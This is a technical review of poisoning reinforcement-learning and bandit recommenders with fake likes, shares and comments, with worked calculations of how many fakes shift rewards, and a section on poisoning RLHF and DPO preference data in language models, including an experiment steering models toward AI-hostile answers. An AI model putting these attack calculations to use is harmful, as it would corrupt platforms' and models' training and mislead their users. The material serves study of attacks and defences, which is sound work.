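# Poisoning reinforcement-learning recommenders with fake engagement, and the defences

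## How recommenders learn from engagement, and how fake engagement gets in

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person, such as the next video in a feed or the products on a shop's front page. Many recommenders learn from engagement, which is what a platform records of people's reactions, such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. These recommenders calculate the reward from engagement, so anyone who can fake engagement can change the reward. Fake engagement is engagement that bots, paid workers or controlled accounts produce to influence a system rather than to express a preference. Using it to make a system learn the wrong thing is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting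 the data a system learns from.

### The learning loop

When a user opens a feed of short videos, the recommender picks one based on what the platform has stored about her (her longer-term interests, the last few videos and what she did with each). It then records her reaction. She might watch to the end and tap "like", or swipe the video away after two seconds. The system converts that reaction into a reward, uses the reward to adjust its policy (the rule by which it picks videos), and repeats the process with the next video.

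Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which choices are made over several steps and each action affects the next situation as well as the immediate reward. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that engineers at Pinterest built and tried on a video platform. The situation, or state, combines a numerical summary of the user's interests with the most recent recommended items and her feedback on each. Each action is to recommend one item from a catalogue of hundreds of millions. The system then adds her feedback (a save, a hide, an exit) to the record of recent items to form the next state, and the process ends when she leaves the platform.

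The aim is the largest total reward over the session, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward that arrives k steps later counts γ^k times its face value. The expected discounted total from a given state onwards is the value of that state. The expected total after showing item *a* in state *s* is the Q-value of that choice:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

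Suppose a sensational clip earns a reward of 1, after which the viewer closes the app, while a cooking video earns 0.6 and the viewer stays for two more videos worth 0.5 each. With γ = 0, the recommender ignores future rewards and prefers the clip. It prefers the cooking video when γ = 0.9, because that video is then worth 0.6 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.455.

To learn Q-values, the system moves its old estimate for a choice towards the sum of the reward it just received and γ times the best estimate for the next state. An item that earns a high reward therefore also raises the estimates for the choices that tend to lead to it, so a false reward for one item can inflate those estimates too.

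Recommenders can also learn offline. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train a policy from a log of past states, actions and rewards. These methods are attractive because platforms already hold such logs, and trying out bad recommendations on real customers costs money. RecoMind alternates between offline training and live use. Its engineers train a model on logged interactions to predict how users react, then train the policy with that model as a simulated user. They deploy the policy, log what real users do, and train again.

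Ben Ayed and colleagues report that, in a live test, their recommender increased the number of videos watched for over ten seconds by 15.81% compared with the existing kind. The company ran the test itself, and the measure is a form of engagement. Ben Ayed and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning at this scale is still rare in live use, so not every large feed is an MDP learner.

### The simpler case: bandits

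Much of the theory of poisoning concerns a simplified learner called a bandit. A bandit repeatedly picks one of several options, called "arms", and observes only that option's reward. It must balance trying different options against using the best one known so far. Its choices don't affect the situations it faces next. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

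A common rule for striking the balance is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. In the form that Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, analyse, the learner picks at round *t* the arm with the highest score

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of arm *i* so far, $N_i$ is the number of rewards recorded for it, and σ measures how noisy rewards are. An arm with few records gets a large bonus, so the learner comes back to it; an arm with many records has to live on its average. A simpler alternative, ε-greedy, picks at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best-looking arm. UCB consults just two stored numbers per arm, the average and the count, and a fake record changes both.

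Real recommenders often use a contextual bandit, which falls between the bandit and the MDP. The learner sees a description of the user before choosing, but its choice still has no effect on which user comes next or in what mood. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate recommendation policies this way because it avoids the complexity of sequences, but that it leads to errors when one recommendation affects the response to the next, as it plainly can in the video feed.

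### Two routes from engagement to reward

*A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward as a pre-defined function containing several factors. The effect of fake engagement depends on how the platform builds that function.

In the direct approach, engineers set a weight for each reaction and add up the weights of the reactions in the log. A hypothetical scheme gives 1 point for watching more than ten seconds, 2 for a like, 4 for a comment, 6 for a share, and minus 5 for hiding the video. A viewer who watches and likes the video yields a reward of 3. An account controlled by an attacker that watches, likes, comments and shares yields 13, more than four such viewers combined. The attacker has not changed the weights, and every log entry is of a permitted kind. Fake reactions add more to the reward when they carry heavier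 weights, and platforms have good reason to put heavy weights on rare, effortful reactions.

The other route puts a reward model in between, a model trained on past engagement that predicts the reward of showing an item to a user. RecoMind does this. Its reward is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities,

$$r_t=\sum_i c_i\,P(f_i \mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $f_i$ is a kind of feedback, $c_i$ its weight, and *P* the model's estimate that this user in this state will give that feedback to this item. With the invented weights above, a video with a predicted 50% chance of a ten-second watch, 10% of a like, 2% of a comment, 1% of a share and 2% of a hide earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.1 = 0.74, whatever the user then does. Kuaishou's OneRec, which serves a large Chinese short-video app, also learns from a trained reward model.

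On this route, a fake like is one training example among many. It doesn't add to any reward directly, and it matters only as far as it shifts the model's predictions. Genuine examples can dilute the attack, but its effects can also spread, because a model that generalises will change its predictions for users and items the attacker never touched.

In RecoMind, an error in the prediction model could spread widely, because the same model supplies the reward, simulates the user, and provides the starting parameters of the policy's network. Ben Ayed and colleagues count it as a merit that this design keeps the new policy close to the proven behaviour of the existing system. That closeness does guard against erratic policies, but if the prediction model has already learned from fake records, the policy would stay close to its errors too.

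### What an attacker can touch

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Four threat models recur in this literature, and results proved or measured under one often do not hold under another.

*Fake-data injection* adds fabricated but valid-looking records and leaves genuine ones untouched. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the attacker can at any round insert a batch of pairs, each with an arm and a reward within the range the system accepts (a click or no click, one to five stars). The learner treats each pair as real, so it updates the arm's average reward, raises its count and advances the clock by one round.

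*Reward perturbation* changes the recorded reward of genuine interactions. Earlier work on attacking bandits usually assumed this kind of attack. In every round the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and its reward $r_t^0$, then picks a number $\alpha_t$ and lets the learner see only $r_t^0-\alpha_t$. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies reward poisoning for reinforcement learning in general. Zeng and colleagues object to the perturbation model because nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers on a restaurant app, and because changes of unlimited size would produce ratings the system immediately rejects. They also argue that the model understates what an attacker can do, since perturbation affects only the arm the learner has just chosen, while a fake account can review any restaurant. These objections seem right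 for outsiders, but the perturbation model would fit much better for an employee or intruder who controlled the platform's own logging.

*Profile pollution* inserts or alters entries in a real person's history to change what that person sees. In MDP terms, it falsifies the state. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) places pollution in the test phase, when the system is already trained, and poisoning in the training phase. It cites an attack that added false views to users' logs on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search through cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) lists other methods, including malware and tampering with web pages in transit.

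*Disturbed inputs after training* change the information the policy uses to choose a recommendation, without changing the log or the learned policy. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) studies this threat. Because the policy itself is unchanged, the effect should stop when the disturbance stops.

Researchers disagree over whether profile pollution or poisoning is more practical. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, prefer profile pollution because, they argue, poisoning requires large-scale access to users or many fake profiles. Zeng and colleagues consider fake profiles the realistic option. The better choice probably depends on the attacker's goal. Controlled accounts are easy to buy on an underground market, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Data Poisoning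 Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, while pollution requires a security breach that reaches each victim. Pollution therefore suits an attacker targeting particular people much better than one trying to shift recommendations across a whole platform.

Fake likes, shares and comments are, in the ordinary case, fake-data injection. Each one is a new record, of a valid kind, from an account the attacker controls or pays for, and the reactions of everyone else stay as they were. Three complications are worth keeping in mind:

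- If the attacker hijacks a real person's account, the false like also enters that person's history, so the same act is profile pollution. Should the platform later train on that history, it becomes poisoning as well.
- If the recommender reads a video's public like count when it ranks, a burst of fake likes disturbs an input straight away, before any retraining.
- Injection in its full form assumes that fake accounts can react to any item and that the system will learn from it. A platform that learned only from reactions to items the recommender itself had shown would leave the attacker less freedom.

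### Aims, knowledge and budget

An attacker may want to promote an item, demote one, or make recommendations worse overall. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates the first two aims with individual sellers and the third with rival platforms. Zhang and colleagues treat demotion as a special case of promotion, because a recommendation list has limited places and promoting enough other items pushes the unwanted one out. They score an attack by the share of targeted users whose top *K* recommendations include the promoted item, and most experiments use a similar measure.

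An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the algorithm and perhaps its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker sees only the system's output. Attacks described as black-box can still assume that the attacker knows a lot. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues call black-box, the attacker does not know the model or when the platform retrains it, but has every user's full activity history. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* reasonably describes that assumption as restrictive. It is also unclear how an outsider would know whether an attack had worked, since recommendation lists are private. *DRLAttack* (2025) addresses this problem with "spy users", additional accounts that the attacker controls, which imitate ordinary users and whose recommendation lists the attacker can read.

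The attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may add or change. Zhang and colleagues cap the number of controlled accounts and the number of actions per account. Zeng and colleagues count the injected records and also add up how far each fake reward lies from the true average of its arm,

$$\sum_s \left|r_s^F-\mu_{a_s^F}\right|$$

which allows comparison with the older perturbation attacks. Other papers state the budget as a share of users, and there the size of the platform matters a great deal. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), fake users amounting to 5% bought a hit ratio of 0.0099 for randomly chosen films on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings. That is about one user in a hundred with the film on their list, and it was roughly 1.2 times the best earlier attack. Five per cent of a research dataset is a few hundred accounts. On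 a platform with a hundred million users it would be five million. Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the users or only a fixed number of records about one item is thus a large part of whether it is practical.

Attackers also have to avoid detection, which limits them as much as money does. A thousand accounts are cheap to run if they all behave identically, but that identical behaviour makes them easy to find.

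### From fake ratings to learning systems

Research on manipulating recommenders predates engagement feeds. It began with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) described an attack on it in *Promoting Recommendations*. Lam and Riedl (2004) gave the practice its lasting name, shilling, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. A shill is someone who poses as a satisfied customer. They warned that unscrupulous producers might find it profitable to lie to recommenders so that their own products were recommended more often than a competitor's.

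Early shilling attacks built fake profiles from fixed recipes. A random attack gave random ratings to the other items in the profile, an average attack gave each of them its average rating so that the profile looked ordinary, and a bandwagon attack rated the target alongside popular items. The survey by Wang and colleagues observes that defenders who work out a recipe can look for profiles that follow it.

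Researchers then began to treat the choice of fake data as a two-level optimisation problem. On the inner level, a recommender (or a stand-in, if the real one is secret) trains on genuine and fake data together. On the outer level, the attacker revises the fake data to make the attack more effective, and the two steps alternate. This approach let researchers adapt their attacks as recommenders moved from matrix methods to deep networks and sequence models.

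Research on attacking learners that update as they go developed alongside the shilling literature. Zeng and colleagues trace it to a 2018 paper by Jun and colleagues, which showed that an attacker could steer UCB and ε-greedy bandits towards a poor arm with a small total change to the rewards. Zeng and colleagues combine the two lines of research by using the fake customers of the shilling literature to attack the self-updating learners of the bandit literature. Earlier shilling research assumed a model retrained periodically on a fixed table of ratings. With a bandit or an MDP learner, fake feedback also affects what the system tries next, and so which genuine feedback it collects.

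### Reinforcement learning as the attacker's tool

In many of the papers that a search for "reinforcement learning", "poisoning" and "recommender" returns, only the attacker uses reinforcement learning.

LOKI, an attack system by Zhang and colleagues, targets ordinary next-item recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from a sequence of past choices. The attacker builds a local simulator out of several such models and trains an agent against it. The agent's state is the sequence of actions it has chosen for a fake account, its action is the group of items from which the account's next choice will come, and its reward is the estimated rise in the promoted items' predicted score among targeted users. Retraining the simulated models after every attempt would take far too long, so the attacker estimates the effect of each added record with an influence function, a formula from robust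 statistics that approximates how a model's parameters would shift. On a set of Amazon beauty-product reviews (22,363 users and 12,101 items), LOKI outperformed the hand-designed attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared it with.

*Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists PoisonRec and CopyAttack alongside LOKI as attacks that use reinforcement learning. CopyAttack's agent picks real profiles from one platform to copy to another. *DRLAttack* uses deep reinforcement learning to attack collaborative filtering, and Su and colleagues train an attacker of this kind for profile pollution. The method appeals to attackers because it needs only feedback on results, not knowledge of the model's structure, though *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that it needs a lot of data and is unstable to train.

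The reinforcement learner is the victim in fewer papers. One presents PARL, an attack that injects fake records into reinforcement-learning recommenders, and the bandit papers also belong to this group. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker learns too. Deciding when and how to falsify rewards is an MDP, which the attacker solves with deep reinforcement learning.

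Success with LOKI or PoisonRec is evidence that a modest number of fake accounts can mislead a model trained on logged behaviour. The recommenders attacked do not explore or use Q-values, so the results do not show how fake engagement affects exploration or how false reward spreads backwards through Q-values. But a reward model like RecoMind's is also a predictor trained on logged behaviour, so attacks on ordinary recommenders are directly relevant to platforms that use such a model. These attacks do not show how a policy would respond to a corrupted reward model.

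## Theory: how fake engagement shifts an estimated reward

Take a single round of estimation. The log contains some fake records, the system fits its reward estimates to the whole log once, and it has not yet recommended anything on the strength of the result. How far have the estimates moved? (Whether the distortion lasts once the system acts on it is a separate problem.)

The simplest estimate is an average. Suppose an item has *n* genuine records with mean reward *m*, and an attacker adds *k* fake ones, each with reward *f*. The new average is

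$$\frac{nm+kf}{n+k}$$

With 900 genuine records averaging 0.10 and 100 fakes at 1, it rises to 0.19. To reach a chosen average τ, the attacker needs

$$k=n\,\frac{\tau-m}{f-\tau}$$

fakes. Doubling the average from 0.10 to 0.20 therefore takes 113 fakes if the item has 900 genuine records, and two if it has ten. The cost depends on the traffic of that one item, and the hundred million other users of the platform don't come into it. New and obscure items are cheap targets.

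When few viewers react, an intruder who can edit the log does only slightly better than one who can only add to it. Changing a genuine 0 to a 1 raises the average by 1/*n*, while adding a 1 raises it by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1), which is almost the same when *m* is small.

### A linear reward model

A separate average for every item works badly in a huge catalogue, where most items have few records. Recommenders therefore predict rewards from features such as topic, creator, length or the viewer's age. In a linear model, a list of numbers *x* describes the item and the viewer, θ is a list of weights, and the predicted reward is $x^\top\theta$, the sum of each feature times its weight. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. With the descriptions stacked in a matrix *X* and the rewards in a list *Y*,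 the solution is

$$\theta=V^{-1}X^\top Y,\qquad V=X^\top X+\lambda I$$

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, attack a learner that uses this estimate.

Now add one record (*x*, *y*). The matrix *V* becomes $V+xx^\top$, and $X^\top Y$ becomes $X^\top Y+xy$. The change in the weights, Δθ, must then satisfy

$$(V+xx^\top)\,\Delta\theta=x\,(y-x^\top\theta)$$

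and a standard identity for inverting a matrix of this form (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{V^{-1}x\,(y-x^\top\theta)}{1+x^\top V^{-1}x}$$

The factor $y-x^\top\theta$ is the fake reward minus the reward the model already predicted. A fake like therefore barely changes the estimate if the model already predicted a like with near certainty.

The factor $V^{-1}x$ sets the direction of the change and most of its size. *V* measures how much evidence the log holds about each combination of features. If features are either on or off and no two ever occur together, *V* is diagonal, and each feature's entry is the number of records with that feature plus λ. Multiplying *x* by $V^{-1}$ divides each feature's value by its entry, so the more genuine records a feature has, the less one more record can move its weight.

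The denominator accounts for the new record's contribution to the evidence. The quantity *h* = $x^\top V^{-1}x$, a form of statistical leverage, is large when the log holds few records with similar features. Adding the fake record moves the prediction for its features a fraction *h*/(1 + *h*) of the way from the old prediction to the fake reward. That fraction is always below 1, so a single fake record cannot move the prediction past the fake reward.

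Rare features have high leverage, so a single fake record changes their weights more. If λ is 100 and a feature has 900 genuine records and a weight of 0.09, one fake record with reward 1 raises the weight by about 0.0009. If the feature has never appeared before, the same record raises its weight from 0 to 0.0099, which is about 11 times as much. With λ = 1, it would raise the weight to 0.5. The penalty acts like λ imaginary records with reward zero, so it gives some protection when there are few genuine records. But it also lowers the estimates for honest newcomers, who have few records too.

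### How false reward reaches untouched videos

Suppose many videos use the same soundtrack, and the model has a feature for it. The log holds 900 genuine records with that feature and a mean reward of 0.10, and λ is 100. Leaving other features aside, the weight is 90/1000 = 0.09. An attacker adds 100 fake records with reward 1, all of them on a single video, and the weight rises to

$$\frac{90+100}{1000+100}=\frac{190}{1100}\approx 0.173$$

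Every video with the soundtrack gains 0.083 in predicted reward, including those that no fake account touched.

Real models usually also have features specific to one video, such as an identifier, and these absorb part of the false reward. If the promoted video, which is new, has its own identifier feature, the soundtrack's weight rises only to 0.133, while the identifier's rises from 0 to 0.433. The model then predicts 0.567 for the promoted video, and the untouched videos gain 0.043, about half as much as before. So the spillover is largest when the model's features do little to distinguish the promoted video from its neighbours.

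For any other description *z*, the prediction changes by $z^\top\Delta\theta$, whose sign and size depend on $z^\top V^{-1}x$. This can be negative, in which case promoting one item demotes another. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but some attackers plan their fakes with influence functions, which estimate the same kind of change using the curvature of the training loss in place of *V*.

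Ma and colleagues study the reverse problem of which recorded rewards an attacker should change to make the learner pick a chosen article for a chosen user, with the smallest total change. Their attacker knows the algorithm and can edit the log, so this is reward perturbation. They leave attacks that add records to future work. Altering the reward of record *i* moves the prediction for the target user $x^*$ in proportion to $x^{*\top}V^{-1}x_i$, so the smallest successful attack makes its largest changes to the records that most affect that prediction. In one simulated trial with five articles, the attack raised the score of the worst article from 0.097 to 0.605, lowered the top two to 0.604, and left the other two unchanged.

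In the learner Ma and colleagues studied, each article has its own weights over user features, so a false reward for one user also shifts the estimates for others. They measured the share of users who got a different article after an attack aimed at one user. In simulations, the median share fell from 43.5% to 3.5% as the number of features rose. On a log of Yahoo! news clicks, it ranged from 7.5% to 54%, depending on the target. An attack that affects fewer other users gives defenders less to detect, since side effects are one of the things they could look for.

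They also prove that an attacker cannot reach some users by changing logged rewards. If the log has no records relevant to the target user for either the promoted article or some rival, changing rewards affects neither estimate, and the rival can stay ahead on its exploration bonus alone. Fake accounts can get around this limit by adding the missing record. With any positive penalty, *h* is above zero for every description that isn't all zeros, so an added record changes the prediction for its own features whenever its reward differs from what the model predicted.

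### Likes, shares and comments

Platforms that add up weighted reactions give the attacker a choice of what to fake. Take the hypothetical weights used earlier. A video has 900 genuine viewings with an average reward of 0.74, and the attacker wants to raise the average to 1.00. The formula for averages gives these numbers:

| Each fake record contains | Points | Fakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| a like | 2 | 234 |
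| a comment | 4 | 78 |
| a share | 6 | 47 |
| a watch, like, comment and share | 13 | 20 |

To raise the average reward to the target of 1 point, an attacker needs only a fifth as many fake shares as fake likes, although a share is worth only three times as much (6 points versus 2). The number needed depends on how far each fake's reward is above the target, which is 5 points for a share and 1 for a like. A fake watch is worth exactly 1 point, so no number of them could raise the average to the target.

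Fake shares still raise the estimated reward more than fake likes when a reward model is placed between the engagement data and the recommender, as in the design of Ben Ayed and colleagues. Suppose a ridge model predicts each reaction from the soundtrack feature, with genuine rates of 10% for likes and 1% for shares. A hundred fake likes raise the predicted probability of a like by 0.083, which adds 0.17 to the reward at 2 points per like. A hundred fake shares raise the predicted probability of a share by 0.090, which adds 0.54 at 6 points per share.

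Fakes of the more heavily weighted signal are also easier to notice. Adding 100 fake likes raises the number of likes from 90 to 190, which might look like a good week, while adding 100 fake shares raises the number of shares from 9 to 109. The better signal to buy depends on the price of each kind of fake and on how closely the platform watches the rates, and the reward formula determines neither.

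### False rewards in multi-step values

A recommender that plans over a session fits each Q-value to the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

so a false reward for one item can reach earlier choices only through the second term.

Fake engagement raises the value of earlier choices only if it raises the maximum value in the state they lead to. Suppose the best honest option in some state is worth 0.70, and fake engagement lifts a clip in that state from 0.50 to 0.90. The clip gains 0.40, but the value of the best choice rises by only 0.20. With γ = 0.9, a choice that always leads to that state gains 0.18, and the choice before that gains 0.162. If only a third of viewers go on to that state, the first gain shrinks to 0.06. If the fakes had lifted the clip only to 0.65, the earlier choices would have gained nothing, because the honest option would still have been the best.

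Fake dislikes spread less easily. If an attacker pushes the estimate for the best option from 0.70 down to 0.30 and the runner-up is worth 0.60, the state's estimated value falls by only 0.10, because the learner can switch to the runner-up.

Shared features make the problem worse, because the same false reward then recurs at every step. In a session of five videos that all use the promoted soundtrack, an inflation of 0.083 per video adds up to

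$$0.083\,(1+0.9+0.81+0.729+0.656)\approx 0.34$$

If every reward estimate is off by at most δ, the values can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times δ when γ = 0.9. The error from fake engagement can change the ranking because it does not raise every option equally. It favours any video that tends to lead viewers to more videos with the soundtrack, even if the video itself has a different soundtrack and no fake engagement.

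### Reward models learned from comparisons

Some reward models learn from comparisons instead of numbers. Developers of language models often train this way, using raters who pick the better of two answers. A recommender can do something similar by treating the video a viewer clicked as preferred to the ones she passed over. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, which gives every option a score *r* and sets the probability that *a* beats *b* to

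$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Because the scores depend on one another, a false comparison between two options can change the prediction for a pair that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that this effect is strongest when the preference between the compared options is nearly certain. Suppose *i* beat *k* in 99 of 100 comparisons, and *k* beat *j* in 2 of 100. The model infers that *i* beats *j* with probability 0.67. One fabricated loss for *i* against *k* lowers that probability to 0.50. Raising it from 0.67 to 0.995, however, would take thousands of fabricated wins, because the probability that *i* beats *k* would have to reach 0.9999.

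Rankings built on these scores can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of language models, and found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence, was enough to change the top model. The removed votes could come from comparisons between any two models, not just the two competing for first place. This result comes from removing votes rather than adding fake ones, and the leader in a close race is easy to change, but the paper also cites work in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top of the same ranking.

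Two recent papers prove how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make such a system learn a particular target policy. Both concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains a policy on it, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, let the attacker add fabricated comparisons to a genuine dataset. For reward scores that are linear in features, take a weight vector $\omega^\dagger$ that makes the target policy the best one. The genuine data pull the fit away from $\omega^\dagger$, and the fabricated comparisons have to cancel that pull, which is the gradient ∇ℓ of the training loss on the genuine data. For RLHF without a penalty on leaving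 the starting policy, they prove that

$$\left\lceil\frac{|\omega^{\dagger\top}\nabla\ell(\omega^\dagger)|}{\xi_{\max}}\right\rceil,\qquad \xi_{\max}=\max_z\frac{z}{1+e^z}\approx 0.28$$

identical comparisons are enough. The constant reflects a limit on how hard one comparison can pull: once the model agrees with it, the pull fades. With no genuine data, only the ridge-style penalty resists, and four comparisons suffice if the penalty and the length of $\omega^\dagger$ are both 1. With genuine data, their general bound grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

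That last result gives a number of fakes that is sufficient, but the attacker may need fewer. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove, for DPO, weakens as the genuine dataset grows and eventually becomes trivial. The theorem therefore doesn't establish in general that the attacker needs a number of fakes proportional to the size of the original dataset, although *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises Nika and colleagues' paper that way. Something like this does hold in the soundtrack example, where the genuine records all bear on the one weight under attack.

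Yang and colleagues' own attacker reverses the labels of genuine comparisons and adds no new ones. Their main theorem covers DPO with log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is linear in its features, up to a normalising constant. Reversing a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by β times the difference between the features of the two answers, where β is a constant of the training method. This shift doesn't depend on the current policy, so planning an attack means choosing fixed vectors that add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the genuine loss at the target policy.

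This analysis also shows what attacks cannot do. No vector is longer than 2β, so an exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/2\beta$ reversals. Yang and colleagues also derive certificates that no attack with *K* reversals can reach the target. For example, ten vectors of length 1 that overlap little (a cosine of at most 0.2 for each pair) add up to a length of at most 5.3, against 10 if they all pointed the same way, so any target that requires more than 5.3 is out of reach. Such a certificate covers only one target policy, and ten reversals might still reach others. In a test on 50 real comparisons, both of their algorithms found all seven reversals of an attack the researchers had planted. This shows that the search works, but gives no evidence that typical targets lie within seven reversals.

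Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that the length of each vector depends only on the two answers, so a defender can calculate it before training. Their defence discards the pairs with the longest vectors, which introduces some bias. A poisoned pair's effect also depends on direction. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, proves that, to a first approximation, the pair's effect on a target preference depends on how well its gradient lines up with the gradient of that preference. This alignment is the counterpart of $z^\top V^{-1}x$ in the linear model.

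It is less clear how far poisoned preferences generalise in large networks. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports on two language models trained by DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to favour answers hostile to AI. Both models came to prefer the hostile answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. The spillover is automatic in the soundtrack example because the videos share a weight, whereas a large network may be able to fit the poisoned examples without changing much else.

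### Where the analogy with engagement logs fails

Yang and colleagues' theorem about reversed labels has an exact counterpart in ridge regression for reward perturbation, where an attacker changes the rewards of existing records, but not for fake-data injection, where the attacker adds records. Changing an existing record's reward by *d* shifts the gradient by a fixed vector proportional to *dx*, whatever the current weights. An added record shifts it in proportion to $y-x^\top\theta$, so its effect weakens as the model's prediction approaches $y$. The bounds and certificates for reversals therefore apply to someone who tampers with stored labels, or to a paid rater who lies about the pairs on his list, but they give no guarantee against new accounts that add likes.

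Nika and colleagues' attacker does add records, which is closer to buying fake likes. But that attacker knows the whole environment and can construct a pair of options with any feature difference, while someone buying fake likes has to work with existing videos. The attacker in the theorem also wants to dictate the entire policy, whereas a seller wants one video in more feeds, which should usually take far fewer fakes. The first difference tends to raise the number of fakes a real campaign needs and the second tends to lower it, so the theorem's counts are a poor guide to that number.

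Yang and colleagues extend their result to linear reward models in RLHF, where reversing a label again shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. They add that this gives no comparable guarantee about the final policy, because the effect on the policy depends on the second stage of training. The same limitation applies to a recommender that trains a policy on a learned reward.

Engagement data also differ from pairwise comparisons. Adding 1 to every Bradley–Terry score leaves all predictions unchanged, but the absolute level of engagement rewards matters, because inflating it across many videos makes long sessions look more valuable than they are. Engagement records also have point values, which comparisons lack, and a fake record worth 13 points shifts a squared-error fit much more than one worth 2.

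The analogy fits best for recommenders that train on pairs of clicked and skipped videos, because a fake account adds comparisons to their training data. The platform still decides which videos appear side by side.

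## Theory: how much fake feedback it takes to redirect a system that keeps learning

A recommender that keeps learning still collects genuine feedback after an attack. That feedback can gradually correct a false estimate, but only for items the recommender still shows. How long the attack's effects last therefore depends on which item has the false estimate and how often the system shows items it rates below its current top choice.

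### A learner that always shows the best-looking item

A greedy learner always shows the item with the highest average reward and never experiments. Suppose item A has 100 clicks in 1,000 showings (10%), item B has 10 clicks in 200 (5%), and these averages match the true click rates. The learner then shows A.

An attacker who wants B shown adds 20 fake showings of B, each with a click. B's average rises to 30/220, or 13.6%, and the learner switches to B. Real viewers still click on B only 5% of the time, so its average falls as the learner keeps showing it. After about 160 genuine showings, B's average is back down to A's 10%, and the learner returns to A.

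In this example, *k* fake clicks keep B in front for about 18*k* − 200 showings. Keeping B in front for a million showings takes about 55,600 fake clicks, and two million takes twice as many, so the number of fake clicks needed grows in proportion to traffic.

The attacker can push A down instead. Bringing A below B's 5% takes just over 1,000 fake showings without a click. The learner then shows B and stops showing A, which means that no genuine viewer gets the chance to click on A and correct its average. The error can last indefinitely. (With exactly 1,001 fakes the margin is tiny, and a run of bad luck for B would bring A back. A margin of one percentage point takes 1,500.)

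In this example, promotion takes less fake feedback than suppression for campaigns of up to about 18,000 showings, after which suppression takes less. But the attacker has to suppress every rival that would otherwise come first, so with fifty rivals like A the threshold rises to about 900,000 showings.

### What exploration changes

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each item's average, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$ for an item with *N* records at round *t*. If clicks are recorded as 0 or 1, 0.5 is a safe value for the noise level σ. When UCB stops showing an item, *N* stays fixed while log *t* keeps rising, so the bonus slowly grows and UCB eventually tries the item again.

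This defeats the suppression attack that needs little fake feedback. After 1,001 fake showings, A and B both average about 5%, but A has 2,001 records and B has 200, so B gets the larger bonus. UCB shows B roughly 1,800 more times, until the counts are about equal, and then returns to A, where genuine clicks start to raise the average again.

To keep A out for longer, the attacker has to push its total below B's and hold it there while the bonus rises. Each fake showing without a click lowers A's average and raises its count, which shrinks the bonus. By the UCB formula, the attacker needs about 12,400 fakes for a run of a million rounds and about 21,300 for a billion. Exploration therefore raises the number of fakes needed over a million rounds to about twelve times what the greedy learner required, but a thousand times more traffic adds only about 70% to that number.

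Most of the theory is about whether an attacker can get a target item shown in nearly every round with a sublinear amount of fake feedback, meaning an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Attackers can do this against the standard bandit learners.

### The first attacks rewrote rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gave the first result on how much fake feedback it takes to redirect UCB and ε-greedy. The attacker alters the rewards, and the paper measures the amount of fake feedback as the total size of those changes.

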